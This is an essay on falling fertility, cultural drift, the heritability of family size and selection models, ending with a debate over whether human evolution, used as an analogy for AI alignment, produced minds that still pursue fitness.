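Robin Hanson is much more pessimistic about culture as a second selection process. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that quotes him at length, sets out his argument that cultural evolution made humanity successful because there were many cultures and the bad ones died out. This process requires enough variety and selection to keep up with a changing environment and to remove harmful changes in norms, and Hanson thinks both have collapsed. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite culture that spans the world. Famine and war rarely destroy a culture any more, while activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the culture will last.

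Technology and business still improve quickly because firms can experiment separately and fail, but one family can hardly change norms about marriage, schooling and parenthood alone. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, Hanson sees falling fertility as a sign that the main world culture is becoming less adaptive. He expects population decline to eventually stop innovation and insular high-fertility groups to replace the present civilization.

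*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts the forecast. It argues that innovation has been so uneven through history that population size can hardly be its main cause. In an interview quoted in the essay, Boyd made a similar point, arguing that universities and other specialized institutions have made progress less dependent on numbers. Hanson replies that Boyd overlooks the relevant economics. He also concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive within the next 50 to 100 years, an estimate that now looks far too pessimistic.

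A more basic objection is that the loss of cultural variety and selection cannot have started the fertility decline, because the decline came first. Births began to fall in France when Europe still had many different peasant cultures and famine and disease still killed many people. The loss might explain why so few cultures have since resisted the decline. Drift in the strict sense is also random, so among separate cultures it should have raised fertility in some and lowered it in others. Fertility has fallen almost everywhere, which suggests either that countries copied one another or that similar conditions lowered fertility in each of them.

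Hanson could answer that a single world culture drifts in only one direction at a time. That would fit the recent decline, but it would fit a worldwide rise equally well, so the decline gives his theory little support. The decline better supports the theories of Boyd and Richerson and of Ihara and Feldman, because they predict smaller families once schooling becomes the way to get ahead.

Hanson's warning about the long run does not depend on drift being the cause. The small-family culture has spread to most of the world in about 250 years, even though its members had fewer children than their neighbours, which makes it one of the most successful cultures in history at winning converts. But the more people adopt it, the fewer are left to convert, and *b* falls towards zero. From then on its numbers depend on births, and they shrink if fertility is below replacement.

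## Will natural selection raise fertility again?

Fertility may eventually rise again on its own. Once the preference for small families has spread to everyone who will adopt it, the next generation comes disproportionately from parents who still have many children. If these parents pass on some of the traits that led them to have large families, through genes or upbringing, their children will also tend to have more children than average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, use this argument to forecast that fertility in Europe and North America will rise well above replacement this century.

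Selection may now act more strongly on the wish for children than it used to, because women who do not want a fourth child can easily avoid having one. If the strength of this wish is partly genetic, human motives should slowly come to serve reproductive success again.

### Selection where nearly every child survives

Selection continues in rich countries even though few children die, because it needs only differences in the number of surviving offspring, and unequal family sizes create these too. If every woman had two children and all survived, there would be no selection on family size. If half of women had four and the other half had none, the average would still be two, but everyone in the next generation would descend from half of the women. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* points out that the number of children approximates overall fitness well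 where mortality is low.

Consider ten women, of whom three have no children, one has one, four have two, one has three and one has four. They have 16 children, an average of 1.6 each. But the average child comes from a family of 42/16, or about 2.6 children, because this average leaves out the childless women and counts the mother of four four times. Weighted by how many children they contribute, the parents of the next generation therefore had about one more child than the average woman.

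Breeders call this difference the selection differential, *S*. For family size it always equals the variance divided by the mean. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that goes with genetic differences. The breeder's equation predicts the change in the next generation's average, *R*, from the two:

*R* = *h*²*S* = *h*² × variance / mean.

If fertility has a mean of 1.6, a standard deviation of 1.3 and a heritability of 0.2, the expected rise is 0.2 × 1.69/1.6, or about 0.2 children per generation. Fertility would rise to about 1.8, then 2.0, and pass replacement in the third generation, after roughly 90 years.

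This assumes that nothing else changes. If more expensive housing or a new social norm lowers everyone's fertility by 0.3 over the same generation, average fertility falls by about 0.1, even though selection has had the predicted effect. The equation gives only the effect of selection, so a forecast must also include other influences on fertility.

### How heritable is family size?

Parents and children have somewhat similar family sizes. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21 across samples. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had. Since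 a mother passes on half her genes, doubling the first figure gives about the heritability of 0.4 that Fisher suggested. But mothers also pass on religion, habits and money, and this calculation counts any resemblance these produce as genetic.

Twin studies help separate genetic from environmental influences on family size. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if genes influence family size, identical twins should have more similar numbers of children. If the correlation were 0.25 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference would give a heritability of 0.2. This method overestimates heritability if identical twins also copy each other's family decisions more than fraternal twins do.

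Collins and Page put most modern estimates of the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* gives a range of 0.25 to 0.5 from twin and family studies, while *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues for about 0.15, based on a study of birth intervals that controlled for outside influences. With the same mean and spread as before, fertility would rise by 0.16 children per generation if heritability were 0.15, and by 0.42 if it were 0.4.

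In Denmark, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 in some of the cohorts that lived through it. The later figures may seem surprising, because selection should long ago have removed variants that reduce fertility. Collins and Page attribute them to people with different genes responding differently to new conditions. A variant that makes someone slightly more willing to postpone children has little effect in a village where everyone marries at 22 and nobody limits births, but it may have a large effect where people can choose.

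Heritability can therefore change again. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after adjusting for social and economic factors, the link between parents' and children's family size was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries had found a stable or growing link. The French figures do not separate genes from upbringing, but they are a reason not to assume that heritability will stay fixed for the next hundred years.

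### The variants found so far

Genome-wide studies look for the genetic differences themselves by testing millions of variants one at a time in very large samples. *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (2016) analysed number of children in 343,072 people and age at first birth in 251,151. Melinda Mills, one of the researchers, explains in Population Europe's *Nurture and Nature* that the 12 loci (places in the genome) together account for about 1% of the variation in age at first birth and 0.2% of the variation in number of children. The strongest variant delays a first birth by about 38 days per copy. Mills expects that even with far more data, genes will predict at most 15–20% of the variation in either trait.

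In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, Mathieson, Day and colleagues (2023) more than doubled the earlier sample, to 785,604 people of European ancestry. They found 43 loci linked to the number of children or to childlessness. Each copy of a fertility-raising variant is associated with 0.012 to 0.025 more children. At 0.02 per copy, 25 people with two copies each would have 46 children between them, compared with 45 for 25 people with none.

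The twin estimates could still be right despite these small effects, because a trait can be fairly heritable when thousands of variants each have an effect too small for present samples to detect. But no one can yet measure most of the genetic variation that a fertility rebound would depend on.

The timing of first sex and first birth may be easier to predict. In *Identification of 371 genetic variants for age at first sex and birth*, Mills, Tropf and colleagues found that scores adding up many small genetic effects predict 5–6% of the variation in these ages. The heritability of age at first birth, estimated from measured variants, rose from 9% among women born in 1940 to 22% among those born in 1965. Later-born women had more control over when to start having children, so the rise fits the idea that genetic differences matter more when people have more choice.

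Few of the known variants seem to act by making people want children. Some act on sex hormones or on the risk of endometriosis, a disease that can reduce fertility. The strongest signal is in the gene *CADM2*, whose variants probably affect births by making people more inclined to take risks. Selection could therefore raise the birth rate partly by favouring people who have unplanned children, without strengthening the desire for children. A contraceptive that required less foresight might reverse that increase within a few years.

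The genetic variants that influence number of children are also partly different in men and women. Mathieson and colleagues estimate a genetic correlation of 0.74 between the sexes for this trait, so some variants that lead a woman to have more children have less effect in her sons.

### Selection in living populations

Selection continues today but changes average fertility slowly, as one variant of the *FADS* genes shows. These genes help the body make certain fats, and the variant rose from under 10% of the European gene pool 10,000 years ago to between 60% and 75% today. Mathieson and colleagues find that each copy is still associated with 0.0134 more children, an advantage of about 0.7%. At that rate, the variant's frequency would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points each generation, and average fertility by less than a ten-thousandth of a child. The variant was slightly more common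 in British people born in 1969 than in those born in 1938, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Mathieson and colleagues tested 53 other regions of the genome where earlier research had found strong past selection, and none had a detectable link with family size now. The variant that lets adults digest milk was among the most strongly selected in human history, but it no longer seems to increase the number of children people have. The samples include only people of European ancestry, many of them British volunteers who are not typical even of Britain, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

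Selection also seems to favour early parenthood. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that, among women with only primary education, those who had their first child later had fewer children in total. The selection gradient was −0.30, which in the usual standardized units means that a delay of one standard deviation was associated with about 30% lower relative fitness. This is only slightly weaker than in pre-industrial populations. The gradient was weaker among more educated women, so further increases in schooling could weaken selection for early births.

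Genetic variants associated with more schooling are also associated with fewer children in several populations, as Jonathan Beauchamp found in American data and Augustine Kong and colleagues found in Icelandic data. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports the same inverse relationship when researchers start from the variants linked to family size. Later first births are a likely reason. These are small average associations within particular populations, and they imply nothing about anyone's worth, because fitness here means only the number of descendants.

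Current estimates of selection are a poor guide to the distant future, because the direction of selection can reverse. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 wills of English men from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. That link generally reversed with industrialization. If richer and better-educated people come to have larger families than others, as some economists now predict, selection on traits linked to schooling could reverse again before it had changed those traits much.

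### A forecast of rising fertility

Collins and Page started from the United Nations' own projection model. In that model, once a country has completed its transition, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years. The results for the end of the century differ greatly:

| Total fertility rate, 2095–2100 | UN-style model | With heritable fertility |
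|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population in 2100 would be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and still growing.

The size of the rise follows almost entirely from Collins and Page's two assumptions, that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution and that nothing else pushes fertility down after the transition. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the selection differential is exactly one child, however low fertility is. Multiplying this by 0.3 gives a rise of 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years, in every country that has completed the transition.

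This model's forecasts have done poorly so far. Fertility in the United States should have risen by about 0.1 in the decade after 2015, but it fell by about 0.2. According to Robin Hanson's summary in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility was to keep falling until about 2060 and then recover to 2.21 by 2100. World fertility had already fallen to about that level by 2026. An earlier forecast did worse. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), Collins and Richards proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but fertility in most of these countries has since dropped again.

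The recent decline does not show that selection is absent, because ten or fifteen years is only half a generation and some of the decline may come from people postponing births. But it does show that other influences can easily outweigh selection over that period, as Collins and Page warn. They mention further changes in income, robotics and artificial intelligence, and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together.

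Danish figures also seem to show selection at work, though they probably overstate the effect. Among people born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with four or more siblings accounted for 15.1% of the births to that cohort by the end of 1994. Nobody in the cohort was older than 26 by then, and people from large families tend to start having children early, so their share probably fell as the others caught up.

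Research on grandchildren provides better support. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* reports that the genes that influence how many children people have also influence how many grandchildren they have. This finding and the Uppsala records both suggest that large families keep their advantage in the next generation, as they must for selection to raise fertility.

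### Will new ways of life keep appearing?

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models fertility as culturally inherited and distinguishes the way of life people prefer from the one they actually live. Colleran explains that the model begins with 80% of people preferring a small-family life, but everyone has a large family because there is nobody with a small one to copy. When someone introduces the small-family life, most people quickly adopt it and births collapse. The other 20% don't adopt it and have more children than those who do. Their children inherit their preference, so fertility eventually recovers.

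In a second version, children can differ from their parents, and people can have several preferences that affect family size. Fertility can then stay low as long as new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, because a family that resisted one may adopt the next.

The disagreement with Collins and Page is therefore about whether resistance to one change carries over to the next. They think it may. People in rich countries already have nearly complete control over births, child deaths are close to zero and women's employment is close to men's, so a new influence would have to differ in kind from those that the growing part of the population has already withstood.

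That is a reasonable argument about the Pill, but smartphones and online dating may be a different kind of influence. The recent fall in births was concentrated among poorer and less educated women, many of whom had kept having children through earlier changes. This suggests that resistance to one cause of low fertility gives little protection against the next.

Inherited differences can even speed up a decline in fertility. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* uses data from 40 developing countries to show that similarity between mothers and daughters first promotes the decline and later restrains it. Before the transition, more skilled parents have more children, so the share of people from skilled families gradually grows. When skilled people then start to have fewer children than others, their larger share of the population makes overall fertility fall faster. The balance later shifts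 towards families that still have many children.

### When inheritance is not enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make a more basic objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. The population can shrink even if the children of high-fertility parents usually have high fertility themselves, because some of them switch to low fertility.

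Their example counts only daughters, so one daughter per woman is replacement. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four-fifths of high-fertility women's daughters and a quarter of low-fertility women's daughters become high-fertility women. In the long run, about three-quarters of women are high-fertility, but average fertility is just under 0.99 daughters, so each generation is about 1% smaller than the last. A researcher studying this population would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility, and might wrongly expect the population to grow.

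The two models differ in whether gains in fertility accumulate. Under the breeder's equation they do, because children of large families fall back only part of the way towards an average that has itself risen since the previous generation. In Arenberg and colleagues' main model, the same share of daughters switches type in each generation, and fertility stops rising once the mix of types settles. The breeder's equation is closer to how genes work, since a woman from a large family who has one child still passes on half her genes, including those that inclined her relatives to have many. Arenberg and colleagues accept that fixed switching rates do not match genetic inheritance, though they also give examples with changing rates in which the population shrinks.

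Their second objection is that "high" fertility is only high compared with other people's, and may itself fall below replacement. Fertility fell across women born from the 1950s to the 1980s in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. It also fell in all 16 groups into which the researchers divide Indian women by region, religion, schooling and type of settlement. This is limited evidence, because most of these populations were still going through the transition, when both sides expect fertility to fall. The American figures are stronger evidence. Religious women in the United States have more children than other women, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

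Collins and Page would probably be right if conditions stayed the same for long enough, because some genetic variation in family size would remain and selection would keep acting on it. But conditions are unlikely to stay the same this century, so Arenberg and colleagues have the better case for that period.

### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

A few religious groups have kept large families in rich countries for generations. Whether such a group grows from its own births depends on two numbers, the surviving children per couple and the share of them who stay. If *c* is the first and *r* the second, the group changes in size by a factor of *cr*/2 each generation, so it grows only if

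*c* × *r* > 2.

A group whose couples have six children each, 90% of whom stay in the group, grows to 2.7 times its size in a generation. A group whose couples have 2.5 children each, 70% of whom stay, shrinks by an eighth, even though its fertility is above replacement.

The first case resembles that of the Amish, a Protestant community in North America that limits its use of modern technology and schools its own children. Amish couples have about six or seven children, most of whom join the church as adults. A population that grows 2.7 times in a 28-year generation doubles about every 20 years, roughly as the Amish have. Colleran names groups like this as prime examples of cultural isolation. Their young people hear similar views on family life from nearly everyone they know.

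Ultra-Orthodox Jews, who follow religious law strictly and mostly run their own schools, also have very large families. In Israel, their total fertility rate has fallen from about 7.5 in the early 2000s to about 6.5. At 6.5, the community would grow even if only a third of its children stayed in it, but if the rate fell to three, more than two-thirds would have to stay.

Religious groups that are less separate from wider society can easily lose enough members to cancel a modest advantage in births. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, even though religious women had larger families.

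Strict communities may retain more of their children over time. The children least suited to such a community are the most likely to leave, so the next generation descends from those who stayed, and some of the traits that kept them there may be heritable. But the attractions of the outside world also change. A growing group may also run short of farmland or public funds, and more of its members may then have to work elsewhere, where they meet people with small families.

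Even steady growth would take a long time to affect a national average. Suppose a group makes up one person in a thousand and multiplies by 2.7 each generation, while everyone else has 1.6 children per couple and shrinks by a fifth. The group would be half the population after nearly six generations, or about 160 years. It would have to maintain its birth rate and retain its young people all that time, while growing from a tiny minority that others could ignore into one of the largest groups in the country.

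This kind of recovery would also not require any change in evolved motives. An Amish couple may want children no more strongly than a couple in Chicago, but live in a community where a large family brings respect and help. If the descendants of such couples became the majority, fertility would be high because their culture had grown faster than others, and it could fall again if that culture changed.

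### Can selection keep pace?

At a heritability of 0.2, selection adds about 0.2 children per woman in a generation. South Korea's total fertility rate fell by that much in four years, from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.72 in 2023. Mexico's fell by more than five children in about two generations, over ten times as fast as selection could have raised it.

How far the population falls also depends on where fertility starts. If fertility starts at 1.6 and rises by 0.2 per generation, it reaches about replacement before the population has fallen by a third. Starting from 0.8, it takes six or seven generations at the same pace, and by then every 100 adults would have been replaced by about six. Selection might still restore growth, but from a population smaller than any South Korea has had for many centuries.

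Selection pushes fertility in the same direction for as long as family size remains heritable, whereas social changes may raise births in one decade and lower them in the next. If ways of life ever stayed stable for two or three hundred years, even weak selection would probably be enough to raise fertility. But new conditions can change which inclinations lead to large families. A woman born in 1900 might have had many children because she disliked planning, and one born in 2000 because she badly wanted them. Selection has had only two or three generations to favour the desire for children, and it will need several more in which that desire still leads to having them.

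## Do eight billion people show that evolution succeeded?

Selection may need centuries to raise birth rates, but some writers deny that anything has gone wrong, arguing that a species of eight billion hardly looks like an evolutionary failure.

### The case for success

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) responds to the AI researcher Nate Soares, who had used human evolution as an example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want another. Cannell proposes to judge evolution's success by the number of copies of the genes that make people human, scaled so that an ordinary great ape species scores 1. Humans then score more than 10,000. This is easy to check, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees.

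Cannell then asks what failure would have looked like. A species clever enough to have sex without having young might have stopped reproducing. If that had happened often, archaeologists might have found ruined cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants. They have found none, and the one species known to have become this intelligent multiplied enormously.

On this view, an individual's failure to reproduce does not show that evolution has failed. In many species only a small fraction of animals ever breed, and selection requires some to leave more young than others. A man who chooses to have no children is no more a sign of failure than a tadpole eaten by a fish. Cannell adds that some people, such as the old nobility with its concern for bloodlines, do seem to aim at something like fitness.

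In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023), Cannell puts the argument more formally. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to suit what their brains make them want. If these wants had conflicted badly with fitness, the world should now have few people in it. It has billions, so any conflict must have had a small net effect.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligent creatures with proxy motives must soon stop reproducing, but the lack of ruins adds little to it. In the comments on the post, Cannell gives other possible reasons for that lack. Intelligence may be rare, or the first intelligent species may usually move beyond biology and leave no room for another. Cannell thinks some combination of these is the likely explanation. If so, the lack of ruins is hardly evidence about how often intelligence ends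 in extinction.

### Selection for existence

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, defends a broader version, in which natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes things that arise easily, things that last and things that cause copies of themselves. Examples are genes, memorable ideas, useful tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. On this view, people were "selected for" existence.

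People have fewer children than they could, but humanity may last a very long time and might spread to other stars. Grace finds this surprising, because few things could ever spread across the universe, and one might have expected human urges that worked in 200,000 BC to fail badly in such different conditions. Grace also thinks there is a large chance that humanity will destroy itself first.

A commenter on *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous science blogger dynomight, makes a similar case. Living things can persist by making many short-lived copies or by being robust. Modern people have fewer children, but they capture more energy than any earlier generation and avoid more of the hazards that could wipe them out.

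This standard is too weak because almost anything can meet it. A dead planet, for example, lasts longer than any species. Survival and control of more resources are also useful for nearly every other aim, such as art, pleasure or knowledge. A humanity that cared nothing for its genes might therefore still spread across the galaxy, and its success would not show that its motives served fitness.

Grace's argument also moves from genes to humanity as a whole. Selection in the ordinary biological sense can favour individuals who leave more young than the rest of their group even if they are driving the group to extinction, so it does not promote existence in general.

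### Total numbers and shares

The same objection applies to Cannell's count of gene copies. In a comment on the original post, TekhneMakre replied that selection changes how common a gene variant is relative to other variants of the same gene, whether the total number of copies rises or falls.

Suppose there are two types of people, with a billion of each. Later, there are 6 billion of the fast-growing type and 2 billion of the slow-growing type. The slow-growing type has doubled, so it looks successful if we count copies, but its share of the population has fallen from 50% to 25%. If this continues, it will become a tiny minority.

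The Price equation, named after the theorist George Price, makes the point exact. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it as

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *w* is fitness, *z* is any trait, a bar marks an average and Δ marks a change. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait have higher fitness. Frank identifies this term with natural selection. The last term covers every other source of change, such as differences between children and their parents.

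To follow the slow-growing type, let *z* be 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, so that *z̄* is its share. If children always belong to their parents' type, the last term is zero and

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

The slow-growing type has a fitness of 2 and the fast-growing type a fitness of 6, so the average is 4. The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two averages, or ½ × 2 − 4 × ½ = −1. Dividing by 4 gives −0.25, which is the fall from 50% to 25%.

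If a disaster cut everyone's reproduction to a tenth, the total would fall from 2 billion to 800 million instead of rising to 8 billion. The slow-growing type's share would still fall from 50% to 25%, because the covariance and the average fitness would both be a tenth as large. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, a study of how to predict the effects of climate change on species, therefore warns conservationists that a genotype can spread while its population dies out.

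Biologists also use absolute numbers. Smith and colleagues describe how J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, calculated a new mutation's chance of survival from the expected number of surviving offspring. The forum post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether selection depends on relative fitness. A commenter on the post points out that relative fitness is a way of rewriting absolute fitness when population size is constant, and adds that population growth is a subject for ecology rather than evolution.

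Smith and colleagues also decline to claim that evolution maximizes fitness under any definition, which is awkward for both sides of the forum debate. During the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre came to accept that evolution has no utility function, meaning that it does not rank possible futures and try to bring about the ones it ranks highest. TekhneMakre still held the narrower claim that a process that selected strongly for one thing produced creatures that plan and work for something else. TekhneMakre calls such creatures "selection-misaligned".

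### Genes that shrink their species

TekhneMakre illustrates the difference between share and number with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than others of their species, but each copy of the gene makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers fall behind while the species gains. Gene B disappears, and gene A spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out.

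Suppose that couples without gene A start with 2 surviving children and couples with it have 2.2. As the gene spreads, both figures gradually fall by half, to 1 and 1.1. Carriers always have 10% more surviving children, so the gene keeps spreading until everyone has it. Couples then average 1.1 children, and the population nearly halves each generation.

Some real genes behave like gene A. In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with one version of the X chromosome produce no working sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so they have only daughters, all of whom inherit the selfish X. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, report that in experiments this chromosome can spread rapidly and drive a population extinct.

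*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic element of this kind, engineered in a mosquito that carries malaria. Females with two copies cannot lay eggs. According to *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, the element reached 100% frequency in caged mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations, and the population collapsed.

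Cannell answers that gene A would fail in the long run by being too successful, and that this produces selection on a larger scale for defences against such genes. Such defences exist in another fly, *Drosophila simulans*. A selfish X chromosome called *Paris* spread through the species across much of Africa over two decades, and genes that suppress it followed a few years later.

When males are scarce, a fly with sons can expect more grandchildren than a fly with only daughters, so a suppressor that restores sons becomes more common whether or not it saves the species. Such suppressors do not always evolve. Price and colleagues report that no one has found one for the selfish X in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, although that chromosome is more than a million years old.

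### Selection among groups

Cannell's broader answer is that selection acts on groups and species as well as on genes. This is true, and Frank shows how to extend the Price equation to groups. A gene like B can spread if groups with many carriers grow much faster than groups with few. Take two villages of 100 people each:

| Village | Carriers of B | Other people | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80, then 144 | 20, then 40 | 80%, then 78% |
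| West | 20, then 18 | 80, then 80 | 20%, then 18% |
| Both together | 100, then 162 | 100, then 120 | 50%, then 57% |

B becomes less common within each village but more common overall, because the village where it is common grows so fast. The gain lasts only while the villages stay different. If people move freely between them, the village with more carriers no longer has an advantage, and B declines.

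Experiments with bacteria show the same pattern. Some bacteria make a substance that benefits all their neighbours, while others use it without making any. *Microbial Primer* reports that the producers win when researchers keep the members of each group closely related, and lose when relatedness is low. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on why some single-celled parasites kill themselves, concludes that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the common good.

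Group selection also works by changing shares, in this case those of groups. It might explain why one species of ape replaced another, but it does not favour a large total population for its own sake. It is also slow, because a species may last a million years before it dies out or splits, while selection among its members acts in each of its tens of thousands of generations. TekhneMakre therefore argues that nearly all the selection that shaped people took place among variants within one gene pool.

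In the dialogue, Cannell replies that most innovation in large companies comes from competition between their own employees, yet the companies still aim at profit. The comparison is poor because a company's directors can promote employees who increase profit and dismiss those who harm the firm, while nobody removes genes that harm the species.

TekhneMakre also objects that no search could ever miss its target if people could look at an extreme result and then decide that the search had been for that result all along. Human numbers became remarkable only in the last few thousand years, long after selection had produced most human motives, so calling a large population the target looks like a choice made to fit the result.

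### What people could do instead

Cannell compares people with other apes, while TekhneMakre compares what people do with what they could do if they wanted more descendants. A salmon that dies at sea could not have reproduced by trying harder, but a healthy couple who stop at two usually could have had a third child. The reason for a failure to reproduce matters to a question about motives. Cannell thinks it makes no difference to evolution, which is correct as far as gene frequencies go.

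Sperm donation is the most dramatic example, because few men show any interest in it though it can produce hundreds of children. dynomight mentions a Dutch man who donated so often that he may have about 1,000 biological children, and thinks no other way of reproducing could produce nearly as many. If one copy of a rare gene variant had led him to donate, about 500 of his children would carry it.

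Most men do not donate sperm, probably because donating offers them almost nothing they are motivated to seek. A donor gains no partner, little status and no child to bring up. Sperm banks did not exist while these motives were evolving, so selection could not have favoured a wish to use them. Some men may also object to having children they will never know. Clinics turn many volunteers away, and many countries limit how many families one donor can help, which keeps most donors far below 1,000 children.

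Only a few men could have so many children through sperm donation. If a country has 10,000 births a year from donated sperm and a million men volunteer, each would father an average of one child per century. A donor can have many children only because so few men want to donate. Sperm donation therefore shows that an individual man could have far more descendants, but not that men in general could.

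For women, the possible gain is much smaller. A woman can bear only so many children herself, and donating eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation. If she donated six times and each donation led to two births, she would have 12 extra genetic children, far fewer than 1,000 but still several times the usual number. Her reluctance to donate is also easier to explain, since donation takes time and carries health risks.

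Cannell points out that some people do pursue reproduction this hard. Some men donate sperm for little or no money, and a few have committed crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agrees that the most prolific donors probably count, as do some women who choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare. Cannell also offers Elon Musk as an example of high fitness without conscious effort. TekhneMakre doesn't count him, because a man trying hard to spread his genes would also donate sperm.

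In a comment on the original post, Cannell objects to using the maximum as a standard. The greatest possible fortune might be $100 trillion, but nobody would say that a person with $100 billion had failed to get rich. This is a fair reply to the case of the Dutch donor, but it does not explain the case of ordinary families. Couples in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, though they could probably raise about four, as many people have actually done.

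dynomight separates two questions that the argument tends to mix, namely whether people still pursue their old goals and whether those goals still add up to fitness. To answer the first, dynomight gave modern people marks out of ten for how strongly they pursue seven goals. Status got 10, parenting 7 and having friends and family 6, and the average was 8.2. dynomight made these numbers up, so they measure nothing, but the distinction is useful. In mismatch accounts of low fertility, the old goals are as strong as ever but no longer lead to many births.

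dynomight also gives the other side. Donation could be an odd exception, and people might have stopped having babies altogether once they had reliable birth control. Instead, many plan their children carefully and go through difficult treatment to have them.

### Growth from fewer deaths

The world's population grew rapidly over the last two centuries mainly because death rates fell before birth rates did. This growth did not require women to want or have more children than before, so a large population does not by itself show that people are motivated to reproduce.

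Earlier growth is no better as evidence. There were a few million people when farming began and about a billion in 1800, so on average each generation was only a little over 1% larger than the last. Smith and colleagues note that density limits all biological populations, because crowding reduces survival or births. For most of history, the number of people therefore depended largely on how many the land could feed. Any motives that led to more births than deaths in good years would have brought the population up to that limit.

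Food does not limit family size in rich countries, so birth rates there do not seem to be falling through the same process, in which humanity reaches the limit of what its technology can support.

Mortality fell partly because parents want their children to live and people fear illness and death. These motives helped bring about clean water, vaccines and better medicine, which saved hundreds of millions of children. The desire to protect a child is also a proxy motive, and by helping more children survive, it served fitness extremely well in modern conditions.

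TekhneMakre argues more generally that people develop technology for many reasons, and that population grows as a side effect of the power it gives them. We can learn what people want by looking at what they do with that power when they no longer need it to survive. In most rich countries, people have used their control over births to have fewer than two children on average. This is better evidence about the motive to reproduce than population size, even though obstacles explain part of the shortfall.

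### Would a shrinking population change the answer?

World population will probably peak this century. Cannell does not count this against the argument, saying that forecasts are not evidence and that everything is temporary over a long enough period. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are evidence about what they want. Low fertility itself is an observation rather than a forecast, since in many countries too few children have been born to replace the present generation of young adults.

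The peak does little to weaken Cannell's argument from population size, however. If fertility everywhere settled at 1.4 children per woman, the population would halve about every two generations, but it would take around 800 years to fall from eight billion to the number of chimpanzees alive now. Cannell would count even a few million survivors as a partial success, since failure in this argument means extinction or something close to it. By that standard nearly every living species has succeeded, and humanity could fail to replace itself for centuries and still count as a success.

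Cannell also says that the choice of measure makes no difference, because no reasonable measure shows humanity to be a failure. This is true of total gene copies and of total body mass, on which a commenter ranks humans behind only the cattle that people breed for food. But share of the human gene pool cannot measure the success of humanity as a whole, because all people together always make up 100% of it. It can only be used to compare some people with others, and by that measure those who have few children usually do worse.

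Another commenter objects that a gene would get a perfect score for reaching a share of 100% while reducing its species from a million animals to ten, though nobody would ordinarily call that outcome success. But the share describes what selection changes and isn't meant to measure whether the result is good for the species.

### Which claims does each side establish?

Cannell's evidence is mainly relevant to the claim that humanity's genes or numbers will fare badly. It shows that they have not fared badly so far and that intelligence and contraception do not quickly lead to extinction, but it cannot show that numbers will hold up in future. Grace's argument is about the future, though it depends on humanity avoiding disasters that Grace thinks quite likely.

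The critics have the better case on what people consciously aim at. Cannell disagrees, arguing that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly seeking fitness. But a man can want heirs without wanting as many descendants as possible, and two successful sons might be enough for him. Soares writes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that he would willingly die to be replaced by something that fulfilled his considered values, but not by something that maximized his inclusive fitness.

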